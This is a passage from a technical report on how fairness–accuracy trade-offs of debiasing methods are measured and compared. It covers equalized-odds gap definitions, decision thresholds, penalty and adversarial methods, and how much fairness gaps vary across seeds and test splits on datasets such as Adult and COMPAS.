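| Han and colleagues | eodd | Apparently the sum |

The signed mean is an unreliable measure of equalized odds because the two differences it averages can cancel. Suppose group B in the example had 112 false positives instead of 16. Its false positive rate would be 0.35, 0.20 above group A's, while its true positive rate would still be 0.20 below. The metric would be zero, even though the classifier would do worse on group B than on group A on both rates. According to AIF360's documentation, however, a value of zero indicates equal odds. In Fairlearn's *ENH added agg argument to equalized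 odds difference and ratio*, the online discussion that led to the package's mean option, one maintainer pointed out this cancellation and another was surprised that AIF360 allowed it. A 2024 entry in AIF360's *Issues* makes a similar complaint, that the package wrongly presents this metric as a relaxation of equalized odds.

Han and colleagues define equalized odds as a condition and give no formula for the gap, but their numbers fit the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates. On Adult, their ordinary network has an equalized-odds gap of 14.2 points between the sexes, and the true positive rates differ by 7.9 points. If the gap were the larger of the two differences, the false positive rates would differ by 14.2 points, and men's false positive rate would be at least 14.2%. Men make up about three-fifths of the actual negatives, so the overall false positive rate would be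 above 8%, but the network's accuracy and F1 imply a rate of only about 6%. If the gap were the mean, the difference in false positive rates would have to be even larger. The sum requires a difference of about 6 points, which is plausible.

The size of the equalized-odds gap depends heavily on whether it is defined as the sum, maximum or mean of the differences in true and false positive rates. For COMPAS and race, Han and colleagues report a gap of 29.0 points and a difference in true positive rates of 20.1 points. If the 29.0 is a sum, the same network has a gap of about 20 points by the maximum and 14.5 by the mean.

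The same ambiguity affects any limit a user sets on the gap. The error-parity package, which implements Cruz and Hardt's group-specific thresholds, equalizes the chosen rates up to a tolerance. A tolerance of 0.10 on the maximum allows a sum of up to 0.20. The simplest safeguard is to save every method's predictions and compute every gap with the same function.

### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

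Raising the threshold lowers each group's true and false positive rates or leaves them unchanged. At a high enough threshold, the classifier predicts "no" for everyone and the equalized-odds gap disappears. A method can therefore appear fair just because its scores rarely reach the threshold.

*Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that remove group information from a model's internal representations of people. Marginal invariance gives the representations the same distribution in both groups, which leads to demographic parity. Class-conditional invariance requires this only among people with the same label, which leads to equalized odds.

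In one experiment they removed half of the high-earning women from Adult, leaving 6% of women and 31% of men with the positive label. They then evaluated each model at the default threshold of 0.5 and at a threshold tuned on validation data (rows set aside for choosing settings) to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Maximising this difference, called Youden's index, also maximises balanced accuracy. The results are averages over three seeds.

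| Model | Tuned threshold | Accuracy, tuned | Gap, tuned | Accuracy at 0.5 | Gap at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Marginal invariance | 0.17 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| Class-conditional invariance | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.06 |

At the tuned thresholds, the ordinary model dominates the marginally invariant one, with higher accuracy and a smaller gap. At a threshold of 0.5, the marginally invariant model has the smaller gap, and neither model dominates the other. The standard deviations of the gaps are at most 0.03, so differences between seeds are unlikely to explain the reversal.

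Near-constant predictions explain the small gap. With these base rates, predicting "no" for everyone would be about 77% accurate, and the marginally invariant model is 78% accurate at 0.5. It labels so few people positive that there is little room for a gap. Parikh and colleagues say the same happens on COMPAS and on a dataset of Taiwanese credit-card clients.

The reversal does not occur on COMPAS, where the marginally invariant model has the smaller gap at both thresholds, or on a Dutch census table, where the ordinary model does. Even on Adult, the threshold does not change every comparison. At both thresholds, class-conditional invariance is more accurate than marginal invariance and its gap is no larger.

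The table also shows why the threshold should suit the performance axis. Tuning for Youden's index lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by six points, because it maximizes balanced accuracy instead. It makes sense to choose each model's threshold on the validation data using whichever metric is plotted, accuracy or macro-F1. One can also plot each model at many thresholds, so that a poor choice of threshold doesn't count against the method. This applies to a single threshold shared by everyone, not to the group-specific thresholds used in postprocessing.

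Some researchers measure performance with AUC, the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Han and colleagues plot it against the equalized-odds gap. But the gap still depends on the threshold, so one axis can describe how the model ranks people while the other describes its decisions at a single threshold. On Adult, the marginally invariant model has an AUC of 0.79 and a gap of 0.06 at a threshold of 0.5. Together these figures look respectable, but at that threshold the model is hardly more accurate than one that always predicts "no".

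### Hard decisions and soft scores

The metrics so far use hard decisions, a yes or a no for each person. Soft metrics use the model's scores instead. They replace the true positive rate with the average score among actual positives, and the false positive rate with the average score among actual negatives. AIF360 has a separate function that computes how much each average differs between groups and returns the larger of the two differences. The demographic parity function described in Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* covers only classification, but the page suggests comparing average predictions across groups when the output is a number.

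A classifier can satisfy a fairness metric computed from thresholded predictions but fail one computed from scores. If every actual positive scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other, a threshold of 0.5 gives both groups a true positive rate of 1, but the average scores of their actual positives differ by 0.3.

Parikh and colleagues found the opposite case on the Dutch census data. They added a training penalty on group differences in average score among people with the same label. At the higher penalty weights, those differences fell to zero, from 0.041 among negatives and 0.028 among positives. But the equalized-odds gap in the hard decisions was 0.081 with a penalty weight of 100, compared with 0.055 for the ordinary model. The groups' score distributions still differed in shape even though their averages matched, so different shares of each group fell above the threshold.

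Defrance and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on how people will use the output. If the system makes the decision itself, hard metrics describe what happens to people. If a judge or loan officer sees the score and then decides, a difference in scores matters even when both scores fall on the same side of a threshold.

Plotting gaps in hard decisions may also favour some methods over others. Several in-processing methods in their benchmark add a penalty based on soft scores to the training objective, so they optimise something slightly different from the plotted gap. The method of Agarwal and colleagues and the error-parity thresholds work on hard decisions, so they optimise the gap itself.

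A classifier can also draw each decision at random, so that a person with a score of 0.8 gets a "yes" with 80% probability. The expected true and false positive rates then equal the average scores, and the hard and soft gaps agree apart from random variation. But drawing decisions at random lowers accuracy. If 80% of people with a score of 0.8 are actual positives, always answering "yes" is right 80% of the time, while a random draw is right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

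### More than two groups

With several groups, Fairlearn subtracts the smallest true positive rate from the largest, does the same for false positive rates, and by default reports the larger difference. Splitting groups into subgroups can increase this gap but never reduce it, because a group's rate is a weighted average of its subgroups' rates. For the same predictions, the gap across combinations of race and sex is therefore at least as large as the gap across race alone.

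Grouping people by sex and race together sometimes reveals a disparity that grouping by either one alone does not show. Suppose the true positive rate is 0.5 for Black women and white men and 0.7 for Black men and white women, with equal numbers of actual positives in each of the four groups. The rate is then 0.6 for women, men, Black people and white people, so there is no gap by sex or by race, although there is a gap of 0.2 between the combined groups.

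Defrance and colleagues evaluate all three arrangements: two groups, several groups (including combinations of attributes), and several attributes checked one at a time. They note that combining attributes quickly reduces statistical power, because each group contains fewer people and its rates are noisier. Many debiasing methods also accept only two groups. If a researcher trains such a method on race alone and then measures the gap over race and sex together, the plot partly reflects that restriction.

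Their benchmark also uses a relative measure, which divides each group's rate by the overall rate and takes the largest departure from 1. In the worked example, this gives 0.22 for the true positive rate (0.50 against 0.643) and 0.53 for the false positive rate (0.05 against 0.106). The absolute differences were 0.20 and 0.10, so the relative measure changes which disparity looks worse. Relative measures give more weight to differences between low rates, which may be appropriate when a false positive is rare but serious, such as a wrongful detention.

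### Which axes to choose

Accuracy suits tasks where false positives and false negatives are about equally harmful, and it allows comparison with the many papers that report it. But it is hard to distinguish methods by accuracy on a dataset like KDDCensus, where always predicting the majority class is right 94% of the time.

Balanced accuracy and macro-F1 both give the rarer class more weight, but only macro-F1 changes with the base rate when the true and false positive rates are fixed. If the worked example had twice as many negatives in each group and the same true and false positive rates, balanced accuracy would stay at 0.769, while macro-F1 would fall from 0.776 to 0.750 because a larger share of the positive predictions would be wrong. Balanced accuracy is therefore easier to compare across populations with different base rates. Macro-F1 is more informative when precision matters in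 practice, for instance when each positive prediction triggers an investigation.

On the fairness axis, the maximum gives the clearest guarantee, since a value of 0.05 means that neither rate differs by more than 0.05. But it doesn't change when only the smaller of the two differences shrinks. The mean and the sum reflect that improvement, but they also let a small difference in one rate offset a large difference in the other. One of the Fairlearn maintainers generally advises computing the two error rates separately, because this makes any trade-off between them explicit.

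Demographic parity is a different goal from equalized odds, and a method can look better by one measure and worse by the other. At the tuned thresholds on Adult, marginal invariance cut the demographic parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the equalized-odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Parikh and colleagues also cite a result that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates. This is because a group's error rate can't be smaller than the difference between its share of positive predictions and its share of actual positives, and demographic parity makes the share of positive predictions the same in both groups. On the original Adult data, where 11% of women and 30% of men are positive, the two error rates must add up to at least 19 percentage points. Equalized odds sets no such minimum, since a perfect classifier satisfies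 it.

Whichever axes the plot uses, the researcher can publish the four confusion-matrix counts for each group and model. With two groups, that is eight numbers per model, from which a reader can recompute performance and the hard-decision gap using any of these formulas.

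## The debiasing methods and the settings that trace out their curves

Most debiasing methods have a control parameter, a number that sets how much accuracy to trade for a smaller gap. To draw a method's curve, a researcher picks a list of values, trains the method at each one and plots the operating points. A method with no such parameter gives a single point, with some scatter if the run is repeated.

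### Changing the data before training

Reweighing, a method by Kamiran and Calders, leaves every row as it is and changes how much each one counts in training. It aims to make the label statistically independent of the group. Independence means that the share of rows with group a and label y equals P(A = a) × P(Y = y). The actual share is P(A = a, Y = y), so each row needs the weight

w(a, y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

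ProPublica's counts of Black and white defendants give these weights:

| | Rows | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Black, new arrest | 1,901 | 0.91 |
| Black, no new arrest | 1,795 | 1.10 |
| White, new arrest | 966 | 1.18 |
| White, no new arrest | 1,488 | 0.88 |

In the weighted data, 46.6% of each group has a new arrest. A classifier trained on that data can still label the groups positive at different rates, because features such as the number of earlier offences predict the label and differ between the groups. This is one reason reweighing often left a large disparity in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments. Reweighing targets demographic parity and has no control parameter.

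Fairlearn's correlation remover changes the feature columns instead. It fits a linear regression of each column on the protected attribute, keeps the part that the attribute doesn't explain, and drops the attribute itself. With two groups, this shifts each group's average to the overall average. Suppose men work 42 hours a week on average, women 36, and everyone together 40. A man who works 42 hours and a woman who works 36 both get the value 40. The control parameter α runs from 0 to 1 and mixes the old and new columns:

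new value = α × (adjusted value) + (1 − α) × (original value).

This method also aims at demographic parity, but it removes only linear correlation. The groups may still differ in how widely their hours vary or in how hours relate to age, and a model such as gradient boosting can detect both differences.

Learned fair representations, the method of Zemel and colleagues, replaces each person's features with a set of membership probabilities. The algorithm places a number of prototypes among the data, and a person's membership in a prototype is higher the closer they are to it. Training minimises

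A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y,

where L_z is the difference between the groups' average memberships, L_x is the error in reconstructing the original features, and L_y is the prediction error. The predicted score is a weighted sum of memberships, so if the groups have the same average membership in every prototype, they also have the same average score. That is demographic parity in soft scores. The thresholded decisions can still differ, and so can the decisions of a new classifier that someone trains on the representation. Raising A_z while holding the other two weights fixed traces a curve.

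### Penalties on group differences

Several in-processing methods add a term to the training objective:

prediction loss + λ × unfairness.

The debiasing methods differ in how they measure unfairness. A gap penalty uses the absolute difference between the groups' average scores. For equalized odds, it computes that difference separately for actual positives and actual negatives and adds the two. It uses scores because gradient descent, which improves a network in small steps, needs a quantity that changes smoothly, and the number of yes decisions changes in jumps.

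These averages can be noisy because training computes them on small batches of rows. Han and colleagues used batches of 32 on COMPAS. By ProPublica's counts, about five people in such a batch would be white defendants with a new arrest, and an equalized-odds penalty would depend on their average score.

The prejudice remover, by Kamishima and colleagues, penalises the mutual information between the prediction and the group, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

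I(Ŷ; A) = Σ P(ŷ, a) × ln [P(ŷ | a) / P(ŷ)], summed over both predictions and both groups.

The penalty is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. For Northpointe's score, which put 59% of Black and 35% of white defendants in the higher-risk category, it is about 0.028. Halving the gap between those rates would cut the penalty to about a quarter of that, 0.007. Its effect therefore weakens as the gap closes, and it tends to leave a small gap unless its weight is very large. A gap penalty has the same strength however small the gap is, so it can close the gap completely, at least on the training data.

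The HSIC penalty (short for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) compares people in pairs. It is large when people in the same group tend to have similar scores and people in different groups tend to have different ones. In matrix form,

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²,

where K holds the similarity of each pair's scores, L the similarity of their groups, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable similarity function, its true value is zero only if the whole distribution of scores is the same in both groups. It can therefore detect differences in shape that a penalty on average scores would miss. Its target is again demographic parity, but of the scores, so it holds at any threshold.

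### Training against an adversary

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train a predictor, which estimates the label, together with an adversary, which estimates the person's group from the predictor's score. If the score doesn't improve the best possible estimate of the group, it contains no information about the group, and demographic parity holds. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so the score can improve its estimate only if the score contains information about the group that the label doesn't.

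Write L_P for the predictor's loss and L_A for the adversary's. At each step the adversary's weights move to reduce L_A, while the predictor's weights move downhill along

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A,

where proj(∇L_P) is the part of ∇L_P that lies along ∇L_A. The first term reduces the prediction loss. Subtracting the projection stops the predictor from reducing its own loss in a way that also helps the adversary. The last term makes the adversary's task harder, and its weight α is the control parameter.

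In a small synthetic experiment, the inputs were a protected variable r and a second variable u correlated with r. Ordinary logistic regression learned a score of roughly 0.7u + 0.7r. Adding an adversary for demographic parity changed the score to roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. The negative weight on r offsets u's correlation with r, which deleting r could not have done. On Adult, Zhang and colleagues report equalized odds to within 1%.

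Their proof that the method reaches the fairness condition assumes that training converges and that the adversary's loss has a convenient shape, which they acknowledge neural networks mostly lack. Han and colleagues found the method hard to control in practice. Its points were scattered across their plots, and a larger weight didn't reliably give a smaller gap. But they trained it with gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before passing it to the predictor, so their result may not apply to the update rule with the projection.

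LAFTR, which Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, introduced, gives the adversary an internal representation of the person instead of the final score. An encoder produces the representation, a classifier predicts the label from it, and an optional decoder reconstructs the original features. The objective is

α × (classification loss) + β × (reconstruction loss) + γ × (adversary's success).

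The encoder, classifier and decoder minimise this sum while the adversary maximises it. Sweeping γ traces the curve.

For demographic parity, the adversary's success is the share of one group that it identifies correctly, plus the same share for the other group, minus one. Suppose a classifier built on the representation labels 30% of men and 10% of women positive. An adversary that guesses "man" for every positive and "woman" for everyone else would correctly identify 30% of men and 90% of women. Its success would be 0.2, which equals the demographic parity gap. The best possible adversary does at least as well, so its success is an upper limit on the gap of any classifier that uses the representation. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the limit applies to the sum of the between-group differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. A trained adversary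 may do worse than the best possible one, so its success can understate the gap.

This limit matters because the plotted results usually come from a new classifier. On Adult, Madras and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output with no fairness term. They plotted the median of seven runs at each value of γ, with α set to 1 and β to 0.

### Turning a fairness limit into row weights

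The exponentiated-gradient reduction of Agarwal and colleagues starts from a limit. It looks for the lowest error such that each group's rate is within ε of the overall rate. For demographic parity the rate is the share labelled positive. For equalized odds there are two, the true and false positive rates. The algorithm attaches a weight λ_k to each limit and considers the sum

error + Σ λ_k × (violation_k − ε).

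Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a game in which one player chooses classifiers to make the sum small and the other chooses weights to make it large. Each round has three steps:

1. Train the base model with costs that reflect the current weights.
2. Measure how far its predictions exceed each limit.
3. Increase the weights on the limits it exceeded and reduce the others, by an exponential formula that gives the method its name.

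The rounds stop when neither player can improve the sum by more than a small tolerance. The final classifier is a mixture of the models from all the rounds and makes each decision with one of them, drawn at random.

For example, suppose the target is demographic parity, the two groups are equal in size, and group A receives too many positive labels. A mistake normally carries a penalty of 1. The current weights might add 0.2 to the penalty for every positive prediction in group A and subtract 0.2 in group B. For an actual positive in group A, a "yes" now has a penalty of 0.2 and a "no" has a penalty of 1, so the algorithm trains on the row as a positive with weight 0.8. An actual negative in group A gets weight 1.2. In group B, actual positives get weight 1.2 and actual negatives get 0.8. If the added penalty rose above 1, "no" would have the lower penalty even for actual positives in group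 A, and the algorithm would train on them as negatives.

Any base model that accepts row weights will work, and Agarwal and colleagues used logistic regression and gradient boosting. For equalized odds, the extra costs depend on both the label and the group, as do the weights in reweighing. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a search over equalized-odds costs can reproduce those weights, even though reweighing targets demographic parity.

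The control parameter, ε, limits how far each group's rate can be from the overall rate, while most plots show the gap between groups. Two groups can be on opposite sides of the overall rate, so an ε of 0.05 allows a gap of up to 0.10 between them. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on debiasing methods, gives the same factor of two for AIF360's grid-search version of the reduction. The limit applies to the training data, so the gap on new data can be larger.

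The grid-search version replaces the game with a grid of cost adjustments. It trains one model for each and lets the user choose among them, so the result is an ordinary classifier that makes no random draws. With two groups, the grid has one dimension for demographic parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, it has three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues considered too computationally demanding to search.

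### What a sweep produces

The table lists what the experimenter can vary in each method. The values in the last column come from Han and colleagues, except for ε, which comes from Agarwal and colleagues.

| Method | Control parameter | Fairness condition | Values tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | None (single point) | Demographic parity | |
| Correlation remover | Mixing share α | Demographic parity | |
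| Learned fair representations | Weight A_z | Demographic parity | |
| Gap penalty | Weight λ | Either, depending on the version | 14, from 0.2 to 4 |
| Prejudice remover | Penalty weight | Demographic parity | 15, from 0.05 to 1 |
| HSIC penalty | Penalty weight | Demographic parity | 15, from 50 to 1,000 |
| Adversarial debiasing | Weight α | Either, depending on the adversary's inputs | 14, from 0.2 to 4 |
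| LAFTR | Weight γ | Either, depending on the adversary's objective | 10, from 0.1 to 5 |
| Exponentiated gradient | Limit ε | Either | From 0.001 to 0.1 |

Methods should not all be given the same list of weights, because a weight of 1 is the strongest prejudice remover setting in the table but would be a very weak HSIC penalty. Users also can't predict the gap from a penalty weight alone. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) describes the usual procedure as trial and error, in which the user raises a weight until the model meets the limit. It proposes adjusting the weights during training instead, so that each weight grows while the model exceeds the corresponding limit. In its experiments, one such run gave more informative representations than a grid of 25 fixed-weight runs under the same limit.

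Sweeping takes a lot of compute because every point requires training a new model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* describes an alternative called YOTO, in which a single network takes the control parameter as an input and approximates the whole frontier. According to earlier work cited in the paper, such a network typically has to be about twice as wide as separately trained ones to match them.

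### Points that a weighted sum cannot reach

A penalty method minimises a weighted sum of loss and unfairness, so it has the limitation described at the start of the report. If the invented classifier B had an accuracy of 0.81, no weight would select it, because B would lie on the inner side of the straight line between A and D on the plot. For any weight, A or D would then have a lower weighted sum than B. A frontier that bends inwards like this is called non-convex.

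*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* replaces the sum with Chebyshev scalarization, which minimises the larger of two weighted shortfalls:

max { w₁ × (error − lowest error), w₂ × (gap − smallest gap) }.

| | Accuracy | Gap | Excess error | Excess gap | Larger shortfall, w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.072 |

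B now has the lowest value, as it does whenever w₁ is between 1 and 3.6 times w₂, so a sweep over the weights would find it. In general, every point on the frontier is the solution for some choice of weights.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a solution may be dominated. With the weights in the table, a classifier with a gap of 0.08 and an accuracy of 0.82 would dominate B but tie with it at 0.06, because the classifier's excess gap sets the maximum. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* therefore removes dominated candidates after training. It also rescales both objectives to a common range before weighting them, and spaces the weights roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, because evenly spaced weights often produce clumps of points.

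These guarantees apply to the exact minimum of the training objective. A neural network reaches that minimum only approximately, and it trains on a smooth loss, while the plot usually shows accuracy and the hard-decision gap. So Chebyshev scalarization can reach the inward-bending parts of the frontier, but a given run may not.

Whether those parts matter also depends on whether random decisions are acceptable. If a system used classifier A for a random third of people and D for the rest, its accuracy would be 0.82 and its gap at most 0.08, which is better than B. Mixing classifiers this way replaces any inward bend in the frontier with a straight line. The exponentiated-gradient reduction already returns mixtures, so using weighted sums does not worsen the trade-offs it can reach. B remains useful for an organisation that must give the same answer to the same application every time.

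### Judging a method on the condition it targets

Demographic parity and equalized odds pull a classifier in different directions when base rates differ. In a group with base rate p, the share labelled positive is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have equal true and false positive rates, their demographic parity gap is therefore

|p₁ − p₀| × |TPR − FPR|.

About 30% of men and 11% of women in Adult have the positive label. A classifier with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 5% for both sexes satisfies equalized odds but has a demographic parity gap of about 10 points. To close that gap, a method has to either give men and women different error rates or make the true positive rate equal to the false positive rate, which is no better than random guessing.

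When its weight is high, the prejudice remover brings the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together, as does any other method built for demographic parity. A plot that shows only the equalized-odds gap would make such a method look like a failure even when it achieves its goal. In the experiment by Parikh and colleagues, for example, marginal invariance nearly removed the demographic-parity gap but widened the equalized-odds gap. Madras and colleagues tested how the choice of objective matters by training LAFTR on Adult with separate objectives for demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity, which they defined as equal false positive rates only. The objective that matched the plotted metric tended to give the best trade-off, especially at small gaps, although its advantage was uneven elsewhere.

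Defrance and colleagues, however, found that LAFTR and the prejudice remover also reached good trade-offs on equal true positive rates, which neither method directly targeted in their benchmark. They suggest that these methods address bias at a deeper level. But the result they discuss comes from ACSPublicCoverage, where the ordinary model's violation between two groups was only 0.021 on their relative measure, so there was little violation to remove.

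If a method has a version for each fairness condition, the comparison should use the version that matches the fairness axis. If it has only one version, a fair comparison plots both gaps and ranks the method against others on the condition they share.

### An equal search

A method can also look better because it was tuned with more trials. Suppose trials on Adult differed only by chance, with the standard deviation of 0.34 accuracy points that Han and colleagues found between runs. On average, the best of 10 trials would be about 0.5 points above the mean and the best of 100 about 0.85 points above it, so the method with more trials would appear about a third of a point more accurate. Choosing settings on validation data and reporting results on separate test data removes most of this advantage. But a longer search is still more likely to find good settings, so every method should get the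 same number of trials.

Han and colleagues come close to this. On tabular data, they used the same network for every method, with two layers of 256 units, and published every control value they tried. They tried a similar number of values for each method, 10 for LAFTR and 14 or 15 for the others.

Methods given the same number of trials can take different amounts of computing time. One trial of the exponentiated-gradient reduction trains the base model at least once per round, while one trial of reweighing trains it once. Reporting both the number of trials and the total training time lets readers judge whether a method's results justify a longer training time. Reweighing has no control parameter, so its trials can vary the base model's own settings, such as the depth of the trees.

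The experimenter should fix each method's range of settings before seeing the test results. A sensible range runs from a value where the method behaves like the ordinary model to one where it predicts almost the same answer for everyone. With a narrower range, a curve may stop short only because nobody tried a stronger penalty. If a range proves too narrow, the experimenter can extend it using the validation data, under a rule that applies to every method.

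Tabular foundation models make it harder to use the same base model for every debiasing method. TabPFN, for example, is a transformer pretrained on synthetic tables that takes labelled rows as part of its input and predicts labels for new rows without further training. Used this way, it has no training loss to add a penalty or an adversary to, but methods that change the data or the thresholds still work. Comparing those methods on TabPFN with penalties on a small network would mix the effect of the debiasing with the effect of the base model.

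### A tuned ordinary model as a rival

Changing a model's ordinary settings can also change its fairness gap. In *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, Das and Dooley (2023) tested how large this effect can be on Adult, COMPAS and the ACSIncome data for Pennsylvania. They used neural architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's design, and none of their main models contained a debiasing step.

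Das and Dooley first drew 100 random configurations from each of three families: plain networks, residual networks (which have shortcut connections between layers) and a transformer for tables. The configurations varied in network size and in training settings such as the learning rate. With results averaged over six seeds, the standard deviation between configurations was more than 0.05 for the demographic parity gap and more than 0.02 for accuracy. Some choices shifted the gap by as much as 0.40. Many of the plain networks predicted the same outcome for nearly everyone, so Das and Dooley dropped that family.

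They then searched the other two families for configurations that did well on both balanced accuracy and a fairness gap. They trained candidates for as little as one epoch (one pass through the data) and promising ones for up to ten. The models they found dominated a set of 12 debiasing methods on almost every combination of family and dataset.

This is weaker evidence against debiasing than it looks. The modern networks came from a long search, while the in-processing methods ran at their default settings on their original base models, such as logistic regression for adversarial debiasing. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the architecture from the benefit of tuning. A fairer test would give each debiasing method the same search, over both its control parameter and the settings of its base model. Das and Dooley did this for one preprocessing method, the disparate impact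 remover, and searching over the whole pipeline recovered some of the accuracy lost by using it.

The study shows that an ordinary model at default settings is too weak a baseline. If a debiasing method narrows the fairness gap by a few points, a different learning rate or network size might have done the same. Tuning the ordinary model for accuracy alone isn't enough either. When Das and Dooley searched that way, the models were sometimes slightly more accurate but had much larger gaps than those from the two-objective search. The stronger baseline is the full set of ordinary models from that search, including those that were slightly less accurate but fairer, plotted on the same axes as the debiased models.

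## How much results move between seeds and data splits

Training the same method twice on the same dataset usually gives two different operating points. If they lie far apart, the ranking of methods in a plot with one run per method can be due to luck. The fairness gap varies much more than accuracy does, and on small datasets its random variation can be as large as the differences researchers want to measure.

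### Sources of variation

A neural network starts from random weights and learns from batches of rows, whose order the training program reshuffles every epoch. A seed fixes the starting weights and the order. Some networks also use dropout, which switches off random units during training. The starting weights, the row order and dropout can each change the classifier even when the data stay the same.

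Splitting the data into training and test rows adds two more kinds of variation. The choice of training rows changes the classifier, and the choice of test rows changes its measured results, even if training is perfectly repeatable. For example, logistic regression normally has a single best solution for a given training set, so a fully fitted model barely depends on the seed. Its fairness gap could be the same over a hundred seeds and still be several points higher or lower on another test set.

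A "±" after a result is hard to interpret unless the researcher says what changed between runs. It omits variation from the data if only the seed changed, and it combines all the sources of variation if everything changed at once.

### Ten runs of an ordinary network

Han and colleagues trained a network without debiasing ten times on each dataset, changing both the seed and the split each time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the ten runs, in percentage points. The equalized-odds gap is apparently the sum of the two rate differences.

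| Dataset and groups | Accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Difference in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 85.35 ± 0.34 | 14.16 ± 3.12 | 7.93 ± 2.88 |
| Adult, race | 85.21 ± 0.27 | 13.12 ± 2.65 | 8.81 ± 2.93 |
| COMPAS, sex | 67.07 ± 0.80 | 19.67 ± 6.02 | 11.54 ± 4.73 |
| COMPAS, race | 67.13 ± 1.06 | 29.03 ± 6.66 | 20.05 ± 3.95 |
| German Credit, sex | 75.42 ± 2.03 | 14.45 ± 11.55 | 2.74 ± 1.76 |
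| ACSIncome, sex | 82.30 ± 0.12 | 3.38 ± 0.61 | 1.75 ± 0.41 |

On Adult by sex, the standard deviation of the gap is nine times that of accuracy. On COMPAS by sex, the standard deviation of the gap is 6 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, two runs of the same network differ by more than 5.7 points about half the time. A debiasing method with no effect would therefore appear to remove more than a quarter of the gap in about one in four comparisons between a single run of it and a single run of the ordinary network.

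The gap varies much less on ACSIncome, where Han and colleagues had 195,665 rows. This suggests that much of the variation comes from the size of the test set.

### What the test set contributes

One can estimate this part of the variation from the group counts. Suppose the test set contains n₀ actual positives from one group and n₁ from the other, and the classifier's true positive rates are r₀ and r₁. The standard error of the difference between the rates, meaning the typical size of its random error, is

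SE = √[ r₀(1 − r₀)/n₀ + r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ ].

The smaller group dominates this sum because its count is in the denominator.

A test set with 20% of the cleaned COMPAS data has about 1,234 rows, and about one in five of them, or 235, are women. If 45% of both sexes have a new arrest, only 107 women and 453 men count towards the true positive rates. The accuracy and F1 that Han and colleagues report imply a true positive rate of about 54%. The standard error is then

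√[ 0.54 × 0.46 × (1/107 + 1/453) ] ≈ 0.054,

or 5.4 points. The women account for four-fifths of the variance. The same calculation for false positive rates gives 4.1 points. The two errors come from different people, so their squares add, and the standard error of the summed gap is just under 7 points.

The ten runs should vary slightly less than this, because their test sets all come from the same 6,172 people and partly overlap. The overlap multiplies the spread by √(1 − 0.2), or 0.89. The next table compares the predicted spread, which assumes that Han and colleagues held out 20% of each dataset, with the spread they found.

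| Dataset, by sex | Difference in true positive rates, predicted | Found | Summed gap, predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2.7 | 2.88 | 2.7 | 3.12 |
| COMPAS | 4.8 | 4.73 | 6.0 | 6.02 |
| ACSIncome | 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.7 | 0.61 |

The Adult figures are based on about 9,044 test rows. Only some 320 of these are women who earn more than $50,000, compared with about 1,830 men. The false positive rates add almost nothing to the error on Adult because they are low and are measured on thousands of people of each sex who earn less than $50,000.

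Test-set sampling alone could thus explain nearly all of the variation in these runs. Training may also contribute, since a standard deviation estimated from only ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter. On Adult, for example, training could contribute a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the total would still be close to 3.12, because √(2.7² + 1.5²) is 3.1.

Because the test sets overlap, the reported standard deviations also understate the uncertainty about results on new people. For the COMPAS classifier's results on next year's defendants, the better measure of uncertainty is the standard error of almost 7 points, even if the population hasn't changed.

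### Why noise makes the gap look larger

Most fairness gaps are absolute values, so random errors in either direction make a small gap look larger instead of averaging out as they usually would.

Consider a classifier with exactly equal true positive rates for men and women. On a COMPAS test set, the measured difference would be too high for women about half the time and too low the other half. Its average absolute size would be √(2/π) times the standard error, or 0.80 × 5.4 = 4.3 points. Taking the larger of two rate differences makes the problem worse, because the maximum picks out whichever has the larger error. For a classifier that satisfies equalized odds exactly, the expected maximum is

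√(2/π) × √(SE_TPR² + SE_FPR²).

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, that such a classifier would appear to have between the sexes. It assumes the classifier has the same overall error rates as the ordinary network.

| Test set (20% of the data) | Mean of the two differences | Maximum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9,044 rows | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| COMPAS, 1,234 rows | 3.8 | 5.4 | 7.5 |
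| German Credit, 200 rows | 8.1 | 12.3 | 16.2 |

On German Credit, Han and colleagues' gap of 14.45 points is no larger than would be expected from a perfectly fair classifier. They mark the dataset as biased, with a warning about the large standard deviation. The equalized-odds figures by sex don't support even that qualified conclusion. A test set of 200 people contains only about 19 women with a negative label, so one more false positive among them raises their false positive rate by about 5 points.

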